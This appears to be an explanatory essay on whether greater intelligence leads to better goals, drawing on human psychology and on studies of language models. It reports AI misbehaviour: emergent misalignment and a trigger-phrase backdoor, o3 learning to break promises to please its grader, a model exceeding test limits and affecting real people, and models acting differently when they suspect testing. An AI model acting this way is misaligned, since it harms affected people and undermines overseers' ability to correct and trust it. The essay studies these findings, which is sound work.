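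The studies' results also varied far more than chance would explain. The overall correlation was −0.19 in samples of women and close to zero in samples of men. Another meta-analysis, *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad* (Michels, 2021), found no meaningful relationship between intelligence and psychopathy, narcissism or Machiavellianism. On this evidence, the statistical version is nearly right about people, at least for these traits, because IQ barely predicts whether someone is callous.

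A clean criminal record is a kind of good conduct, but it is weak evidence of good goals. Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues cite many studies in which people with lower intelligence committed more crimes, and a review that found that higher intelligence protects people against offending. But a clever person with no concern for others may avoid crime because a well-paid job is a safer way to get money, and clever offenders may be harder to catch.

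### Knowing what is right and doing it

Zakharin and Bates (2025), in *Higher cognitive ability linked to weaker moral foundations in UK adults*, found that people who scored higher on intelligence tests tended to endorse six "moral foundations" less strongly. These are basic moral concerns such as care, equality and loyalty, which the researchers measured with a questionnaire. The pattern appeared in both of their studies, which had 1,320 participants in total. According to PsyPost's *People with higher cognitive ability have weaker moral foundations, new study finds*, 463 of them took the intelligence tests about two weeks after the questionnaire, and 857 did both in one session. Intelligent people might still be better at moral reasoning.

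This does not show that intelligent people are less moral. Someone who reports weak feelings about loyalty might be selfish, or might have decided after some thought that loyalty is overrated. The questionnaire also measures what people say matters to them, and they may act differently.

The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust investigated whether people who are unusually good at moral reasoning act on it. In a 2014 study, they asked nearly 600 American professors, including ethicists, other philosophers and professors outside philosophy, about everyday matters such as voting, giving to charity, keeping in touch with their mothers and replying to students' emails. They could check some of the answers, for example against voting records. Overall, the ethicists behaved no better than the others.

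The clearest gap between opinion and conduct concerned meat. Among the ethicists, 60% said that regularly eating the meat of mammals was morally bad, against 19% of the professors outside philosophy. The two groups differed much less in behaviour, as 37% of the ethicists had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, against 45% of the professors outside philosophy. Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner later surveyed 417 professors in German-speaking countries and again found that ethicists behaved no better on most issues. Vegetarianism was an exception. The ethicists in that survey disapproved of meat more and reported eating less of it.

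These studies are evidence about whether moral knowledge leads to action, which the realist argument for moral convergence requires. They don't compare people of different intelligence, since ethicists are probably no more intelligent than physicists or historians. A few ethicists do seem to change their behaviour because of an argument, but if moral knowledge reliably controlled action, professional ethicists should stand out more than they do. A realist can reply that ethicists disagree with one another and may not have found the moral truth yet.

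### Wise reasoning and political loyalty

The psychologist Igor Grossmann and his colleagues study a kind of thinking that intelligence tests mostly leave out. In *Wisdom, bias, and balance*, they give three examples: recognising the limits of one's knowledge, expecting circumstances to change, and looking beyond one's immediate self-interest. They measure this thinking by asking people to talk through a conflict, such as a quarrel between friends, and scoring their reasoning.

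In a 2013 study of 241 Americans, Grossmann's team found that people who reasoned more wisely had better relationships and were more satisfied with their lives. Intelligence was unrelated to well-being. This suggests that wise reasoning and intelligence are different things. The study does not show whether wise reasoning improves well-being or the reverse, since people with happy relationships may find it easier to be wise about quarrels.

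In 2017, Justin Brienza and Grossmann compared social classes in an online survey of 2,145 people and a laboratory study of 299. People from higher social classes, who tend to do better on tests of abstract thinking, reasoned less wisely about conflicts with other people. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for cognitive ability. Their explanation is that people with less money depend more on one another and so get more practice at resolving conflicts. In *The Strengths of Wisdom Provide Unique Contributions to Improved Leadership* (2018), Grossmann and Brienza argue that wise reasoning has benefits of its own for leadership and public debate. If so, schools that teach only abstract reasoning might do little to close the wisdom gap.

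Grossmann has also found that people reason more wisely about a friend's unfaithful partner than about their own. A person's intelligence is the same in both cases, so something else must explain the difference. The most likely explanation is that strong feelings and personal interests stop people from using abilities they have.

Politics may have a similar effect. Dan Kahan and colleagues tested this with 1,111 American adults in an experiment they published in 2017. They showed some participants these invented results for a skin cream:

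| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| **Used the cream** | 223 | 75 |
| **Did not use the cream** | 107 | 21 |

Only 75% of the people who used the cream got better, compared with 84% of those who did not. At a glance the cream seems to work, because 223 is the biggest number. Participants who were good with numbers were more likely to interpret the results correctly.

Other participants saw the same numbers relabeled as data on crime in cities that had or had not banned people from carrying concealed handguns. Participants did better when the correct answer suited their politics, by about 25 percentage points among people who were weak with numbers and about 45 points among people who were good with them. Kahan argued that the numerate participants did the harder calculation mainly when the easy answer was unwelcome.

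If that is right, greater skill can make people better at defending what their side already believes. Intelligence would then serve a goal such as group loyalty without improving it. But the finding may not be reliable. In 2021 Emil Persson and colleagues repeated the experiment on a large scale and found no good evidence that bias grew with numerical skill. People still favoured answers that suited their politics, however good they were with numbers. The safer conclusion is that intelligence does not protect people from this bias, but it may or may not make the bias worse.

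### Scientists and perpetrators under the Nazis

Some people, including the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, try to settle the question with history. In his 2023 blog post *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson accepts that a superintelligence could care only about paperclips, just as some people with IQs of 180 care mostly about heroin, but he denies that this would happen easily. He replaces the orthogonality thesis with the "Pretty Large Angle Thesis", the view that intelligence and goals are loosely connected but not independent.

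Aaronson first argues that anyone who accepts the practical version of the thesis has to see education as morally neutral, useful when people who share your values receive it and dangerous when others do. The world would have been better off if A. Q. Khan, who helped to spread nuclear weapons technology, had never learned how to build the weapons. But on the whole, Aaronson argues, education has widened people's sympathies and helped to end slavery, a view of history close to Pinker's.

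Education could have done all this even if the practical version is true. Schools make people better at planning, but teachers also praise fairness and punish bullying, and novels help readers imagine other people's lives. Most pupils also arrive with some concern for others, which a lesson about slavery can extend to people they have never met. A machine with no such concern could learn the same facts without being moved by them, so its conduct might not improve.

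Aaronson's second argument is that the Second World War was a huge test of the thesis. He writes that leading German scientists such as Max Planck and David Hilbert despised Nazism, while most of the professors who supported it were second-rate. He argues that the Allies had Einstein's successors, the codebreakers and the clearest philosophers, and won partly because the more moral side attracted the more thoughtful people.

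Some eminent and highly educated people have also behaved very badly. Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark each won the Nobel Prize in Physics, and both were fervent Nazis who campaigned against "Jewish physics". Eight of the fifteen officials at the Wannsee Conference, which coordinated the murder of Europe's Jews, had doctorates. Otto Rasch, who had two doctorates, commanded one of the mobile killing units that shot Jews in Ukraine.

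At Nuremberg, the American psychologist Gustave Gilbert gave intelligence tests to 21 of the leading Nazis on trial. Their average IQ was about 128, which about 3% of people reach. The lowest score was 106, for the propagandist Julius Streicher, and the highest was 143, for Hjalmar Schacht, a former head of the central bank, whom the court acquitted.

These cases show that high intelligence does not guarantee decency in humans. They are much weaker evidence on whether it makes decency more likely, because the defendants had risen to the top of a government, and people of low intelligence rarely do. Suppose that a country has a million adults, of whom 100,000 are very intelligent. Suppose also that intelligence improves conduct, so that only 2% of the very intelligent would help to run a murderous regime, compared with 4% of everyone else. That leaves 2,000 willing people in the first group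 and 36,000 in the second. If the regime gives top jobs to 1 in 100 of the willing people in the first group and 1 in 9,000 of those in the second, it will have 20 very intelligent leaders and 4 others. A psychologist who tested only the leaders would conclude that intelligence and cruelty go together, even though the very intelligent people in this country are half as likely as everyone else to be willing to help the regime.

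Aaronson's examples have the same weakness. Many of the great scientists who worked for the Allies were Jews, or had Jewish relatives, and had fled after the Nazis drove them from their jobs. They could not have joined the other side, whatever their goals. Victory in the war is also a poor measure of morality, because the Allies included Stalin's Soviet Union, which did most of the fighting against Germany on land and had killed millions of its own people.

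Comparing how often people joined in, across whole groups that had a choice, would be better evidence. About 45% of German doctors joined the Nazi party, a far higher share than among Germans in general. That counts against the view that educated people saw through Nazism. But membership helped a doctor's career, and the party had driven out Jewish doctors, so even this figure does not isolate the effect of intelligence.

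### From people to other minds

Even a strong link between intelligence and good conduct in people would be weak evidence about machines. Humans evolved in groups, and nearly all of them inherited some affection for others, a sense of shame and a wish to be trusted. Intelligence might improve the conduct of people with these motives by helping them see who will get hurt. It would not improve the conduct of a machine in this way if the machine did not care whether anyone got hurt.

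The link could also come from a shared cause. A child with enough food, a safe home and good teachers may grow up both cleverer and kinder, even if neither quality produces the other. A computer has no such childhood, so this cause would not produce the link in machines. If Railton is right that people learn facts and ethics partly through the same abilities, machines might share the link, but only if they learn in a similar way.

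Human intelligence also covers a narrow range. If callousness (a lack of empathy and remorse) kept falling as intelligence rose, at the rate found in the psychopathy studies, a machine 50 standard deviations above the human average in intelligence would be 8 below the average in callousness. (A standard deviation measures how widely people vary, and hardly anyone is more than 4 from the average.) We have no reason to trust that figure, because the data stop at the most intelligent humans. For the same reason, the data cannot rule out moral convergence at levels of intelligence far above the human range.

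Many people nevertheless seem to assume that what holds for humans also holds for machines. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (2026), ran nine preregistered studies with 3,895 participants, mostly in Britain. In some of the studies, participants read about either a man called Tom or an AI called OmegaAI. Both began with very low intelligence, and then a scientific breakthrough made them superhumanly intelligent. Participants rated the character of Tom or OmegaAI before and after the change.

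In one of these studies, 362 people read instructions to think of intelligence only as skill at achieving goals, much as Bostrom does. They expected the more intelligent AI to have greater moral competence, meaning more knowledge of moral rules and a better ability to predict the effects of its actions. That is reasonable, since even the paperclip machine would be good at both. But they also expected greater moral motivation, meaning more concern for fairness, helping others and avoiding harm. Their ratings of the AI's motivation rose by 1.07 standard deviations, about twice the 0.56 rise for Tom. They also trusted the AI much more than before, while their trust in Tom hardly changed.

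In the last study, Myers and Everett asked 365 people directly what the increase in intelligence would change. People again expected both competence and motivation to improve, but competence to improve more. They thought the AI would become both more trustworthy and more dangerous. Across the nine studies, intelligence had an inconsistent effect on how dangerous the AI seemed.

These experiments are evidence about people's intuitions, and Myers and Everett point out that the orthogonality thesis could be true or false whatever the public believes. OmegaAI is fictional, and participants read only a few sentences about it. Some may have had a sensible reason for their answers, such as assuming that engineers able to make an AI so intelligent would have taken care to make it safe. But the story mentioned only an increase in intelligence. If people react to real systems in the same way, they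 will tend to trust a more capable AI more, whether or not anyone has checked its goals.

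## Evidence from AI systems: do more capable models have better values?

People tend to expect more intelligent AI to be kinder, and there are now enough AI systems of different sizes to test this. Most of the evidence is about language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

Engineers first train a language model to predict the next word in a huge amount of human writing, which gives it broad knowledge and lets it imitate many kinds of writer, both kind and cruel. They then fine-tune it by training it on a smaller set of examples, such as conversations in which an assistant answers politely. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several outputs, a person or program called a grader scores them, and training makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. Some graders reward code that passes its tests. In safety training, graders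 reward honesty or refusing to help with a crime.

A language model's final goal is hard to find. The wire factory program had a scoring rule that its programmer could read and replace, but a language model consists of billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and nobody can identify which ones hold its goal. The reward comes from a grader that belongs to the training process and is usually absent when people use the finished model, so the reward is not a goal inside the model either. Dung avoids this problem by using "goal" to mean a pattern in a system's behaviour, so a model that reliably tries to pass tests has passing tests as a goal. This definition is workable, but a model's behaviour can change a great deal with the wording of a request, and then it is unclear which pattern to count. Researchers have mostly measured things that are easier to observe, such as moral judgements,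 choices between imagined outcomes, and conduct during a task.

### Closer to people or further away?

*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) tested 75 versions of language models, with 0.27 billion to about 1,000 billion parameters. The test came from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people around the world decided whom a self-driving car should save when someone had to die. Takemoto generated 10,000 such dilemmas by varying nine factors, including the age and social status of the people in danger and whether they were crossing the road legally.

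The study measured how much each factor changed a model's choices. Suppose people save pedestrians 65% of the time when they are crossing legally and 35% of the time when they are not. Legality then scores 0.30. A model that always saved the law-abiding group would score 1.00, which is 0.70 away from the human figure. Combining the gaps for all nine factors gives the model's overall distance from human judgement, and that distance shrank as models grew:

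distance is proportional to (number of parameters)^−0.10

Each tenfold increase in model size cut the distance from people by about 21%, so a model a thousand times larger would be about half as far away. Size accounted for about half the variation between models. Models that reasoned at length before answering were also closer to people, and reasoning helped small models most.

Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, found a trend in the opposite direction. Kirgis asked 21 models from six companies to rate 116 short descriptions of bad or odd behaviour from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong). In one, a student copies a classmate's exam answers, and in another, an employee jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year. A nationally representative sample of Americans had already rated the same descriptions.

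The models ranked kinds of wrongdoing in roughly the same order as people did. But at almost every company, the larger and more capable models were further from the American average. They gave more weight to care, fairness and liberty, and less to loyalty and authority. Kirgis saw this pattern on a chart that reduces all the ratings to two dimensions, and didn't report how large the trend was, so it can't be compared directly with Takemoto's 21%.

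Both findings can be true, because the studies measured different parts of morality. The Moral Machine is mainly about whose life to save and hardly touches loyalty. A model could come to agree with people that saving five lives is better than saving one, and also stop rating it as wrong for an employee to mock his own company. The studies also used different human baselines. Takemoto used decisions from 233 countries and territories, though most came from Western countries, while Kirgis used a single American survey.

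The range of models tested may matter even more. A model with 0.27 billion parameters may barely follow a dilemma about a crash, so its choices will be partly random. A somewhat larger model will choose more like people do simply because it understands the question. Kirgis tested well-known models that could presumably understand every description. Models may therefore approach human judgements as they become able to understand the dilemmas, and later move away in a direction that depends on how their makers train them.

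*Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to the second half of that story. It compared 106 models with about 95,000 people who answered an international survey of values. The advanced models formed a tight cluster at the edge of the human range or beyond it. Most models were further from the nearest country than any two countries were from each other. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to companies deliberately training models to be stable and controllable tools. They did not test that explanation by training the same model with and without such methods.

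### More consistent preferences

A model could agree with people on many questions without having any settled values. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested for such values by asking 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and then checking whether each model's choices were consistent with one another.

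Mazeika and colleagues checked for circular preferences, like those of the trading program that paid to swap fruit and ended up where it started. The largest models had circular preferences in less than 1% of sets of three outcomes, whereas a model that chose by tossing a coin would have them in 25%. Larger models' choices also came closer to those of an agent that gives every outcome a score and prefers the higher one. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named their own highest-scoring option more than 60% of the time.

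This is roughly what Jessica Taylor's argument predicts, since she thought that agents resolve inconsistencies in their preferences as they become more capable. But consistent preferences can be bad ones. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would give up about ten American lives to save one Japanese life. Larger models were more opposed to gaining power by force, which is encouraging. They also gave lower scores to futures in which their own preferences had changed, as Bostrom's argument about goal preservation predicts. Mazeika and colleagues point out that these were only stated preferences, which do not show that current models actively resist changes to their values.

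The larger models' preferences were also more alike. Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because companies train their models on much of the same text, while Zhang and colleagues attribute it to later training. Either cause would make models agree whether or not their shared values were good, so the agreement alone doesn't show that they are approaching the same moral truth, as a believer in moral convergence might suggest.

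Some of the consistency may also come from the way researchers average the answers. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two wrongs was worse, using 12 sets of questions for each model. The answers fitted a single ranking of moral principles at least loosely in 36 of the 60 sets, and firmly in only 8. Reversing the order of the two options changed the ranking, or changed how the answers failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. Yet when the researchers averaged each model's answers across all 12 sets, four of the five models appeared to have a stable ranking, and the four rankings were nearly identical.

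Mazeika and colleagues averaged over the order of the options, so a model that always picked the first option would have looked indifferent instead of inconsistent. This weakens the evidence that any one model has settled values. It is a weaker explanation for why large models did better than small ones, because both were averaged the same way. Wasson and colleagues tested the models with step-by-step reasoning switched off, and the models might be steadier with it on.

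### Emergent misalignment

If a model's values and abilities are separate, it should be possible to change one without much affecting the other. Jan Betley and colleagues did something close to this in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), though the result surprised them. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for coding help and the assistant supplies code with security holes without disclosing the flaws. The examples contained nothing about ethics or about AI and humans.

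Afterwards the model behaved badly in conversations that had nothing to do with code. It said that AI should enslave humans, praised dictators and gave dangerous advice. On a set of selected questions it gave answers like these about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. In another version of the experiment, the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The code was the same, but the model's behavior elsewhere did not get worse. So the deceit in the examples, rather than the faulty code itself, apparently caused the bad behavior.

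In another version, the training examples contained insecure code only when a trigger phrase appeared in the request. The resulting model gave malicious answers when the phrase was present and almost never when it was absent, though its knowledge was the same in both cases.

Later in 2025, Edward Turner and colleagues produced a cleaner effect in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, reckless financial advice or encouragement to do dangerous sports. Some of these models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, while 99% of their answers were coherent. Coherence is a crude test of ability, since a model can write clear nonsense, but the models had plainly not broken down.

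These experiments support independence in one respect. A small amount of training, far less than it took to make the model capable, turned its conduct from good to bad and left it fluent. The model's intelligence did not prevent this. The experiments also lend some weight to the practical version of the orthogonality thesis, because companies fine-tune models every day, though not normally on examples of sabotage.

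The experiments also count against independence in one respect. Training a model to write bad code made it behave badly in other areas too, which would not have happened if its dispositions were separate. A plausible explanation is that a model has learned from human writing what sort of person hides flaws in a customer's software, and fine-tuning makes it imitate that sort of person in general. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a paper by researchers at OpenAI, reported evidence for this. It identified a pattern of activity inside the model that was associated with villainous characters and became stronger in the misaligned versions. Training on a few hundred good examples largely reversed the misalignment.

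This fits the view that models learn values together with knowledge. An engineer might be able to make a model that sabotages code but is otherwise kind, though the easiest method would produce one that is unkind in other ways too. Bostrom's picture of freely varying goals accurately describes which combinations can exist, but it is misleading as a guide to which ones this kind of training readily produces.

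Good conduct can spread in the same way. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) describes how OpenAI rewarded a model for traits such as truthfulness in realistic situations and saw broad improvements on other tests of conduct. Samyani and Jozdien repeated this on an open model with 20 billion parameters, and its behaviour improved in areas the training had not covered. The results were much weaker on other models, perhaps because the newer ones had less room to improve or needed better training examples.

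*Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026) found that a model's moral values can interfere with its ability to judge grammar. When asked to rate the grammar of sentences about good and bad deeds, many open models marked sentences down for describing bad deeds. On a scale from −10 to 10, one model gave a grammatical sentence about abandoning children −3.77 and a sentence about paying for clean water 9.29. When the researchers reversed the model's internal signal for moral goodness, its grammar ratings became more accurate.

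Railton had suggested that removing a machine's ethical sensitivity would damage its other abilities. Here, disrupting a moral signal improved the model's ability to rate grammar. This hardly refutes Railton, because rating grammar is a very narrow skill and his argument is about learning to deal with other people. But it does show that a link between values and abilities isn't always helpful. The strength of this confusion between morality and grammar had almost no relation to model size.

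### Learning to please the grader

Researchers can deliberately make a model behave worse, but ordinary training for capability may also change its aims. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reinforcement learning had taught versions of OpenAI's o3 to aim at the grader's approval instead of what users or developers wanted. Normally, no one can tell from a model's behaviour which aim it has, because a good grader approves of exactly what developers want.

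Højmark and colleagues therefore gave the models false beliefs that made the two conflict. They made two copies of each version of o3 and trained both on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. One copy's documents implied that the grader rewards finishing a task at any cost, while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty. The other copy's documents implied the reverse. Each copy then faced a task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The table shows the percentage of attempts in which each copy broke the promise.

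| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The later version broke more promises in one column and fewer in the other, whereas a model that had simply become less honest would have broken more in both. Its honesty had come to depend much more on what it believed the grader wanted. Later versions also sided with the grader more often on coding tasks. In other experiments in the paper, an open model trained to cheat on tests was more than twice as sensitive to the grader's preferences as the ordinary model.

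These versions of o3 had received no safety training, and the released model may differ. Højmark and colleagues do not claim to know whether the models pursue approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model whose makers published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect.

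Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Much as in natural selection, a trait spreads if the model already shows it sometimes and outputs that show it score better than average.

Suppose a model cheats in 1% of its attempts at a coding task, and cheating scores a little better, so each round of training multiplies the odds of cheating by 1.1. The model will cheat in 54% of attempts after 50 rounds and 99% after 100. If it had started at 0.01%, it would reach about 1% after 50 rounds and 58% after 100. A lower starting rate delays the rise in cheating, and a grader that catches cheating can reverse it.

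In real training, the advantage of a trait changes as the model improves. Still, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes the training of a language model, found that a trait's starting frequency and its advantage together predicted its later frequency better than the starting frequency alone. Trait frequencies sometimes changed sharply during training. When the engineers changed the rewards to discourage misbehaviour, the same approach predicted how far the misbehaviour would fall.

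Unlike narrower habits, seeking reward works on almost any task. A habit of writing short programs helps only where the grader rewards short programs, whereas a model that works out what each grader rewards can score well everywhere. *Physics of RL*, a study of a simplified mathematical model, concludes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, even when it is rare at the start. The framework from van der Weij and colleagues also predicts that varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks.

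Companies give their models varied training because it makes them more capable. If these predictions are right, the same training also leads models towards pleasing graders rather than towards morality. Capability and goals would then be connected in models trained this way, and you could infer something about a model's aims from how it became capable. That would count against the statistical version of the orthogonality thesis for these models, but it would not support the idea that more capable models converge on morality.

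### Conduct from one model to the next

Newer models sometimes behave better than the ones they replace. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 behaved better than the earlier Sonnet 4.6 on most measures, including risky behaviour it initiated itself. The company's more capable Opus and Mythos models behaved better still, so in that comparison conduct improved with capability. But Anthropic also found that Mythos 5 behaved slightly worse than the earlier Mythos Preview.

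A more serious case occurred in the summer, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated computer network and left it connected to the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the limits of the test in 9 of 43 attempts, in ways that affected real people and organisations. Partly because of incidents like this, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Mythos 5.1, raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned conduct from "very low" to "low".

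Mythos 5.2 followed in November and was clearly more capable. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that in 30 hours it translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. METR (2026), an independent organisation that tests AI models, called it a substantial step above the previous version on tasks with checkable answers.

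Anthropic did not raise its risk estimate again, despite the model's greater capability. It still rated the risk as low, and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz tentatively agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anthropic had an obvious reason to work on its models' conduct after the AISI incident, so the steady estimate does not show that capability has no effect on conduct.

Good conduct is also getting harder to confirm. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. A model may also behave well because it suspects it is being tested, and may then behave differently in ordinary use. In Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2, internal signs of such suspicion were connected to the model's choices in 43% of conversations, up from 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure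 the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema complains that the company says very little about whether the suspicion made the model's conduct better or worse.

### Separating capability from safety training

Several of these studies measure judgement, which can improve without any change in motivation. For example, Anthropic examined the internal workings of Mythos 5 and concluded that when the model took reckless or destructive actions for a user, it was aware that they were transgressive. The later version of o3 sometimes broke its promise even though its written reasoning acknowledged the conflict. A model that scored perfectly on the Moral Machine might also act against its own judgement.

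A model can agree more closely with people without having better values. Participants in the original Moral Machine experiment tended to save people of high social status over people of low status. A model that learned to prefer executives to homeless people would therefore move closer to the human average, but few moral philosophers would call that progress. Similarly, the drift that Kirgis found could be a moral improvement, a political bias, or some of each, and we can't tell which from the distance to a survey average.

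The hardest problem is that capable models also tend to get more safety training. Companies spend more on their best models and have more reason to worry about them. Takemoto compared models within the same families and took release dates into account, but could not separate size from everything that comes with it. These invented figures for how often a model behaves badly show how misleading that can be:

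| | Little safety training | Much safety training |
|---|---|---|
| **Small model** | 20% | 5% |
| **Large model** | 20% | 5% |

In this example, a model's size does not affect its conduct. But if companies release only small models with little safety training and large models with a lot, the public will see bad conduct fall from 20% to 5% as models grow, and may conclude that intelligence makes them good.

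To separate the effects of capability and safety training, researchers would need to vary both. They could train models of several sizes on the same text, then give some models of each size no safety training, some a little and some a lot. Even the models without safety training would need enough fine-tuning to answer questions, because models without any often give unusable replies, but the fine-tuning examples could avoid ethical subjects. The researchers would test judgement and conduct separately, and compare small and large models that had the same amount of safety training. If bad conduct fell with size even in models without safety training, that would be the first good evidence that capability itself improves a model's values. If it stayed level, safety training would be the more likely cause of the improvements people have seen. Bad conduct might also rise with size, as the work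 on reward-seeking suggests.

Even if larger models had better values, those values might come from their training text, since a larger model also absorbs more of the decency in human writing. Researchers could test this by training models of different sizes on text with much less moral discussion, or much more cruelty. If the larger models still behaved better, moral convergence would look more plausible. If they were crueller than the smaller ones, their values would be coming from the text.

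Takemoto calls such controlled experiments impractical at the size of today's leading models. Researchers could afford to run them on smaller models and check whether the trend was steady enough to extend to larger ones. They should also include some harmful training, because more capable models may learn more from whatever they are taught. Betley and colleagues found that training on insecure code harmed GPT-4o's behavior more than that of the older and weaker GPT-3.5. If large models also learned more from good examples, greater intelligence would make the choice of training more important, but people would be no more likely to choose good training.

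## Whether wisdom can be made to catch up

No matter how intelligent machines become, people still have to decide how to train them and what else to build. Those who think humanity makes such decisions badly have proposed three main remedies: improve people's motives, slow the growth of dangerous capabilities, or use AI to help people think. Each proposal depends in a different way on whether intelligence leads to good goals.

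### Drugs for better motives

Persson and Savulescu think people inherited motives too narrow for the power they now have. In *The Perils of Cognitive Enhancement* (2008), they called for research into moral bioenhancement, the use of drugs or genetic methods to strengthen motives such as sympathy and a sense of justice. They would keep moral education, but they doubt it can work fast enough, since great moral teachers have been trying to improve people for some 2,500 years.

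In *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation*, the philosopher Thomas Douglas (2011) defends a more modest claim, that people may sometimes use such methods on themselves. He gives the example of James, a judge who grew up among racists and knows that the feelings he acquired there incline him towards harsher sentences for African-American defendants. If a drug weakened those feelings, it is hard to see why he shouldn't take it.

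John Harris, a philosopher who supports most other kinds of human enhancement, has several objections. One is that prejudice usually rests on false beliefs, so the cure is education and better reasoning. This is a mild form of the view that greater intelligence brings better goals. Douglas replies that some racial aversion has little to do with what people believe about other races, and that a feeling can fade while the belief behind it remains. For example, gradual exposure can cure a fear of spiders in someone who still thinks they are poisonous. The weak link between intelligence and callousness also suggests that better reasoning would not be enough.

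Harris's best-known objection is about freedom. He argues that there is no virtue in doing what you could not avoid, and quotes Milton's God, who made people "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Douglas answers that people already restrict their own temptations in ways that seem harmless. A man who keeps cheating on his partner might stop going to a certain bar, and tell his friends so that he would be embarrassed if they saw him there. Persson and Savulescu go much further and imagine a "God Machine" that reads everyone's thoughts and changes the mind of anyone about to commit murder. They argue that preventing the murders could be worth the lost freedom. Harris's objection is stronger against this machine than against James's drug, because James chooses the drug for himself.

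Nicholas Agar does not object to the aim of moral bioenhancement. In *Moral bioenhancement is dangerous* (Agar, 2015), he accepts that a treatment could in theory give everyone the outlook of a committed environmentalist. But he thinks real treatments would almost certainly be cruder, and would make people morally worse by strengthening some parts of moral thinking out of proportion to the rest.

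Experiments on existing drugs give some support to this worry. In 2010 Molly Crockett and colleagues gave volunteers a dose of the antidepressant citalopram. The volunteers became less willing to approve of directly harming one person to save several, and also less likely to reject unfair offers in a bargaining game. Whether that is a moral improvement depends on how much harm and fairness should each count. In 2011 Carsten De Dreu and colleagues reported that Dutch men who had inhaled the hormone oxytocin favoured their own group more. Other researchers have since had trouble repeating some of the best-known oxytocin findings, so it is not clear that any existing drug reliably changes moral motives.

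Even a perfect drug would help only if dangerous people took it. Douglas cites a survey of nineteen traits in which respondents were least willing to enhance empathy and kindness. Suppose a million people have access to a catastrophic tool, and all the risk comes from 10,000 of them, who each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of using it in any year. The yearly risk that at least one of them uses it is about 9.5%. If everyone else takes the drug but only a fifth of the dangerous people do, the risk falls only to 7.7%, although more than 99% of the million have taken it.

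Persson and Savulescu saw this problem in 2008 and concluded that safe moral enhancement should be compulsory, like fluoride in the water. A government would then have to decide which motives are good and resist the temptation to make its citizens obedient. Russell's physiologists could inject themselves first, but a government could run such a programme well only if it already had much of the wisdom the programme was supposed to supply.

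The drug would do more about climate change, which Agar says is the danger Persson and Savulescu discuss most in connection with it. Millions of ordinary people contribute to climate change, and if most voters cared more about distant strangers, they could pass laws that everyone else would have to follow.

### Choosing the order of inventions

Instead of changing their motives, people could try to control which technologies they develop first. Bostrom proposed this in 2002 and called it differential technological development. People would slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, so that the protection is ready in time. Nobody would have to give up an invention forever. *Differential Technology Development* (2022), by Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues, develops the idea by distinguishing technologies that make a risky one safer, defend against it, or replace it, as other refrigerants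 replaced CFCs.

A small change in timing can greatly reduce the risk of catastrophe. Suppose the means of making dangerous viruses will be widely available in ten years, good defences will take fifteen, and each year in between carries a 10% chance of catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. If researchers finish the defences two years earlier and governments delay the dangerous technology by two years, only one unprotected year remains, and the chance falls to 10%.

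Von Neumann saw that the two kinds of technology are hard to tell apart, and AI is hard to classify. Teaching a model to follow instructions makes it safer, but also more useful to criminals and more profitable, and the profits pay for the next model. One response is to slow all development of the most capable AI systems. The August 2026 Noahpinion blog post *Should we pace AI self improvement* presents this as a way to gain time for other precautions, such as better AI alignment and tighter security around biology laboratories.

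### The campaign to pace AI

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, defines pacing in *How to pace the US frontier* as controlling when AIs above a given level of capability are developed in a country or worldwide. The word caught on in July 2026, when 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. The signatories warned that companies could be close to automating AI research, after which capabilities might grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them.

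The signatories also explained that the companies would not simply slow down because each company and country is under intense pressure not to do so alone. They said the world lacks the technical and political tools to slow down together, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build them. They did not ask for a slowdown itself. The tools would work like the inspection agreement that would let two peaceful neighbours stop building missiles.

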